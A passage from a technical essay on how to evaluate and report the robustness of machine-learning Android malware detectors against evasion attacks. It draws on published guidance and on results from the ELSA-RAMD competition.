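Researchers may leave out the other entries because they think them obvious. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack must start from an input the model classified correctly, which changes the denominator of the ASR. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out that most evasion tests assume the data do not change over time, so readers cannot judge how long a result might hold unless the report includes dates.

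The budget entry may need to include running time as well as the number of steps. Suya and colleagues found that papers on transfer attacks usually give every attack the same number of steps, even though steps take longer in some attacks than in others. When they gave each attack the same amount of time instead, some attacks ran more steps and succeeded more often.

### Earlier guidance

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third could settle disputes. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes, and more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate, meaning it didn't adequately account for what an attacker could do to the learned system. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases.

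One of the ten mistakes is an "inappropriate baseline", by which Arp and colleagues mean the methods a new system is compared with, not its detection rate before an attack (d0). They recommend including simple models and methods that don't use machine learning. In one of their tests, a simple linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, on the same data. An evaluator of a hardened detector needs both kinds of baseline, a sensible reference detector and its d0.

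They advise evaluators to define the threat model precisely, assume in most cases an attacker who adapts to the defence, and test with white-box access where possible. They don't prescribe general performance measures because the right choice depends on the application. An evaluator could therefore follow their advice on threat models and still report only how much detection dropped.

Carlini and colleagues give more detailed instructions, based mostly on failed defences of image classifiers. They ask evaluators to report accuracy on unmodified inputs and to describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They also propose checks that can reveal a faulty attack:

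- White-box attacks should succeed more often than attacks with less access.
- A larger budget should never lower the success rate.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference once the search has finished.
- Random changes should not find evasions that the main attack missed.

The check on budgets applies to the attack by Yang and colleagues that succeeded less often against a classifier with a drift detector when it changed 100 features instead of 50. An attacker allowed to change 100 features can stop at 50, so the lower success rate shows that the attack used its extra budget badly. It is not evidence that the defence resists attackers with larger budgets.

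Not every check applies to malware. Carlini and colleagues expect an attack with an unlimited budget to reach 100% success, since the attacker could replace one image with another from a different class. A malware author doesn't have that freedom, because the program has to stay malicious. If a detector is monotone, meaning that added content can never lower a file's score, an attack that only adds content has an ASR of zero at any budget. In that case, failing to reach 100% does not mean that the attack is faulty.

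Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". An ineffective defence could pass them all. The table for A and B has the same limitation. It makes a result easier to interpret and compare, but it does not strengthen a weak attack.

### The ELSA-RAMD competition

A competition can set many of these choices for all participants. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari organised the Robust Android Malware Detection competition for SaTML 2025, a conference on secure machine learning. It is part of the ELSA-RAMD benchmark, named after the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. According to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, participants trained detectors on the supplied data, ran the organisers' evaluation code themselves and submitted the results.

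The competition had three independent tracks. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and reports the results. The detector it proposes, also called DeepTrust, won the first track. Participants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. For the two tracks on evasion, the test set contained 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector qualified only if its false-positive rate was at most 1%.

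In the feature-space track, the attacker knew the features and could change up to 25, 50 or 100 of them. The problem-space attack modified real apps, with at most 100 changes and no knowledge of the features. Both tracks ranked detectors by d1 after the attack, using the 100-change limit, and used detection before the attack only to break ties. A detector that caught little malware to begin with therefore could not win either track just because the attack reduced its detection only slightly.

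Both attacks use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of changes, tries each one on the detector, and combines and mutates those with the lowest scores. It stops when the app evades detection or after a fixed number of rounds. The table gives detection rates from both tracks at the limit of 100 changes.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Before the attack | After problem-space attack | After feature-space attack |
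|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.2% | 35.8% | 0.2% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 19.9% |

DeepTrust was not an official entry in the problem-space track, so C-PCT ranked first there. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new data in stages and is trained to keep its earlier correct answers. The table gives its starting rate from the problem-space track. Its starting rate in the other track was 59.6%.

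C-PCT led although it missed about four in ten malicious apps before any attack. Whether a defender should prefer it depends on how much malware is disguised. If we weight d0 and d1 by the shares of undisguised and disguised malware, Drebin catches the most malware of the four official entries when less than about 20% of malware uses this attack. SecSVM catches the most between 20% and 40%, and C-PCT above 40%.

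C-PCT's lead also disappears under the feature-space attack, where it detects only 3 of 1,250 malicious apps. Averaged over the two attacks, C-PCT detects 18.0% and SecSVM 8.6%. In the per-sample worst case, C-PCT detects at most 0.2% and SecSVM at most 5.4%. The feature-space attacker knows more, and some of its changes may be impossible in a real app, so a defender might reasonably give that result less weight. But C-PCT's 35.8% detection rate depends on which attack the evaluator ran.

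In the feature-space track, DeepTrust kept 19.9% and the runner-up, SecSVM, kept 5.4%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe this as a relative improvement of 266%, which is so large partly because SecSVM kept so little. The absolute lead is 14.5 points, which is far too large to be due to chance with 1,250 malicious apps.

Detectors that meet the same cap on false positives can still have different false-positive rates. On the 5,000 benign apps, DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms and Drebin raised 18. Drebin's threshold could have been lowered without exceeding the cap, which might have increased its detection both before and after the attack. In DeepTrust's development tests, which relaxed the cap, training a network on disguised examples raised its detection after 25 feature changes from 15.3% to 37.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose from 0.38% to 1.56%. Some of the apparent gain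 in robustness may come from flagging more apps of every kind.

The third track measured how well detectors performed as apps changed over time, with no attack and no cap on false positives. Drebin, the detector that evasion attacks defeated most completely, won this track with an average F1 score of 0.793 over four test sets, just ahead of DeepTrust at 0.782. C-PCT came last with 0.616.

### What the competition's attacks leave untested

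DeepTrust scored 77.7% after the problem-space attack, a remarkably small loss of less than one point, but its design gives a reason for caution. DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of neural networks. The first, trained heavily on disguised examples, decides if it is confident that the app is malicious. Otherwise, a second network and an anomaly detector may decide, and if they don't, the first network's score stands. An attacker who watches the final score does not know which network produced it.

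Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intend this to hinder an attacker who improves a file step by step. The competition's genetic algorithm works this way, choosing changes by the final score alone. It may fail because no permitted changes evade DeepTrust, or because the score is a poor guide to finding the ones that do. An attacker who knew the design could look for changes that lower both networks' scores at once, but the competition's code includes no such attack. The 77.7% therefore shows resistance to one search method, and DeepTrust's worst case could be much lower.

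Public evaluation code also lets participants prepare for the test. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose their training settings with a search that rewarded detection after feature-space attacks of 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits as the competition. The rules allowed this, but Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence only with attacks used to develop it tends to overestimate robustness. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* re-evaluated PAD-SMA and showed how much testing with a limited set of attacks can overestimate robustness.

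The functionality check is limited too. Before the problem-space attack begins, a tool tries each change on the app and discards those that corrupt it or cause build errors. If some of the rebuilt apps no longer behave as malware, as happened in the tests by Scano and colleagues, the attack produces less working malware than the detection rates suggest.

A later edition could keep the common data and ranking and add attacks that participants haven't seen, including some designed for the leading entries. It could also set every detector to the same false-positive rate. Fixed attacks would still be useful because they test every entry the same way with little effort.

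### Whether to release surrogate models

Other researchers can check a transfer result most easily if they have the surrogate. Carlini and colleagues call releasing code and trained models one of the most useful ways to get evaluations right eventually. They report that when Athalye and colleagues re-examined published defences in 2018, rebuilding the defences took five times longer than testing them. They also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones, so making re-evaluation easier could help a great deal.

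A surrogate can also help attackers, and how much depends on how the evaluator made it. Another surrogate built from public data is unlikely to give attackers much they don't already have, since Rigaki and Garcia found that published malware models worked about as well as surrogates trained on antivirus products' verdicts. A surrogate trained on a vendor's private files, or one that closely copies a deployed product, carries more risk.

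Evaluators can also share material selectively. Herzog and colleagues note that the code for one well-known method of disguising Android apps is available on request from its developers. An evaluator could share a sensitive surrogate the same way, while publishing its architecture, the number and source of its training files, and its overlap with the target's training set. A vendor can calculate that overlap from file fingerprints without releasing any files. But outsiders without access have to trust the result.

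### A minimum test for small budgets

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Two detectors, three levels of knowledge, four attacks, five budgets and three test periods make 360 combinations. Few research groups could match the 379,680 attack evaluations in *REPLICANT*.

An evaluation that leaves out combinations can also miss how the factors interact. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) varied the data, features, classifiers and training settings when hardening Android malware detectors. It found that training on realistic disguised malware helped only under some conditions, and that the model's architecture and the structure of its features strongly affected the results. Testing a defence on one architecture therefore doesn't show whether it would help on another.

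Much of what an evaluator should report requires no extra attacks. Counts, denominators, dates, overlap and results by category come from records the evaluator can keep anyway. If an attack finds the smallest change that lets each file evade detection, the evaluator can sort the files by the size of that change and plot the detection rate at every budget from a single run. For a transfer test, the evaluator needs to prepare the files only once per surrogate, and every detector can then score them.

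A small project could therefore limit itself to four runs on each detector, using the same malicious files and the same measured false-positive rate:

1. The unmodified files, which give d0.
2. The files after random permitted changes, as a control.
3. A transfer attack from a surrogate with a documented training set.
4. A white-box attack adapted to the defence, with enough steps that doubling them makes no difference.

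If the evaluator cannot get the model's parameters, as with a commercial product, a query attack can replace the white-box one. The report should then claim resistance only to attackers with query access and the number of queries tested. With either attack, the evaluator should save every verdict, test a random sample of the files that evaded detection to see if they still work, and give intervals for d1.

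If even this is too much, testing fewer files is better than dropping an attack. With 300 files instead of 1,000, the intervals for the white-box results would be about 15–24% for A and 23–33% for B. B's lead would be less certain, but the reader could still see that A's advantage under transfer does not hold against an attacker who has the parameters.
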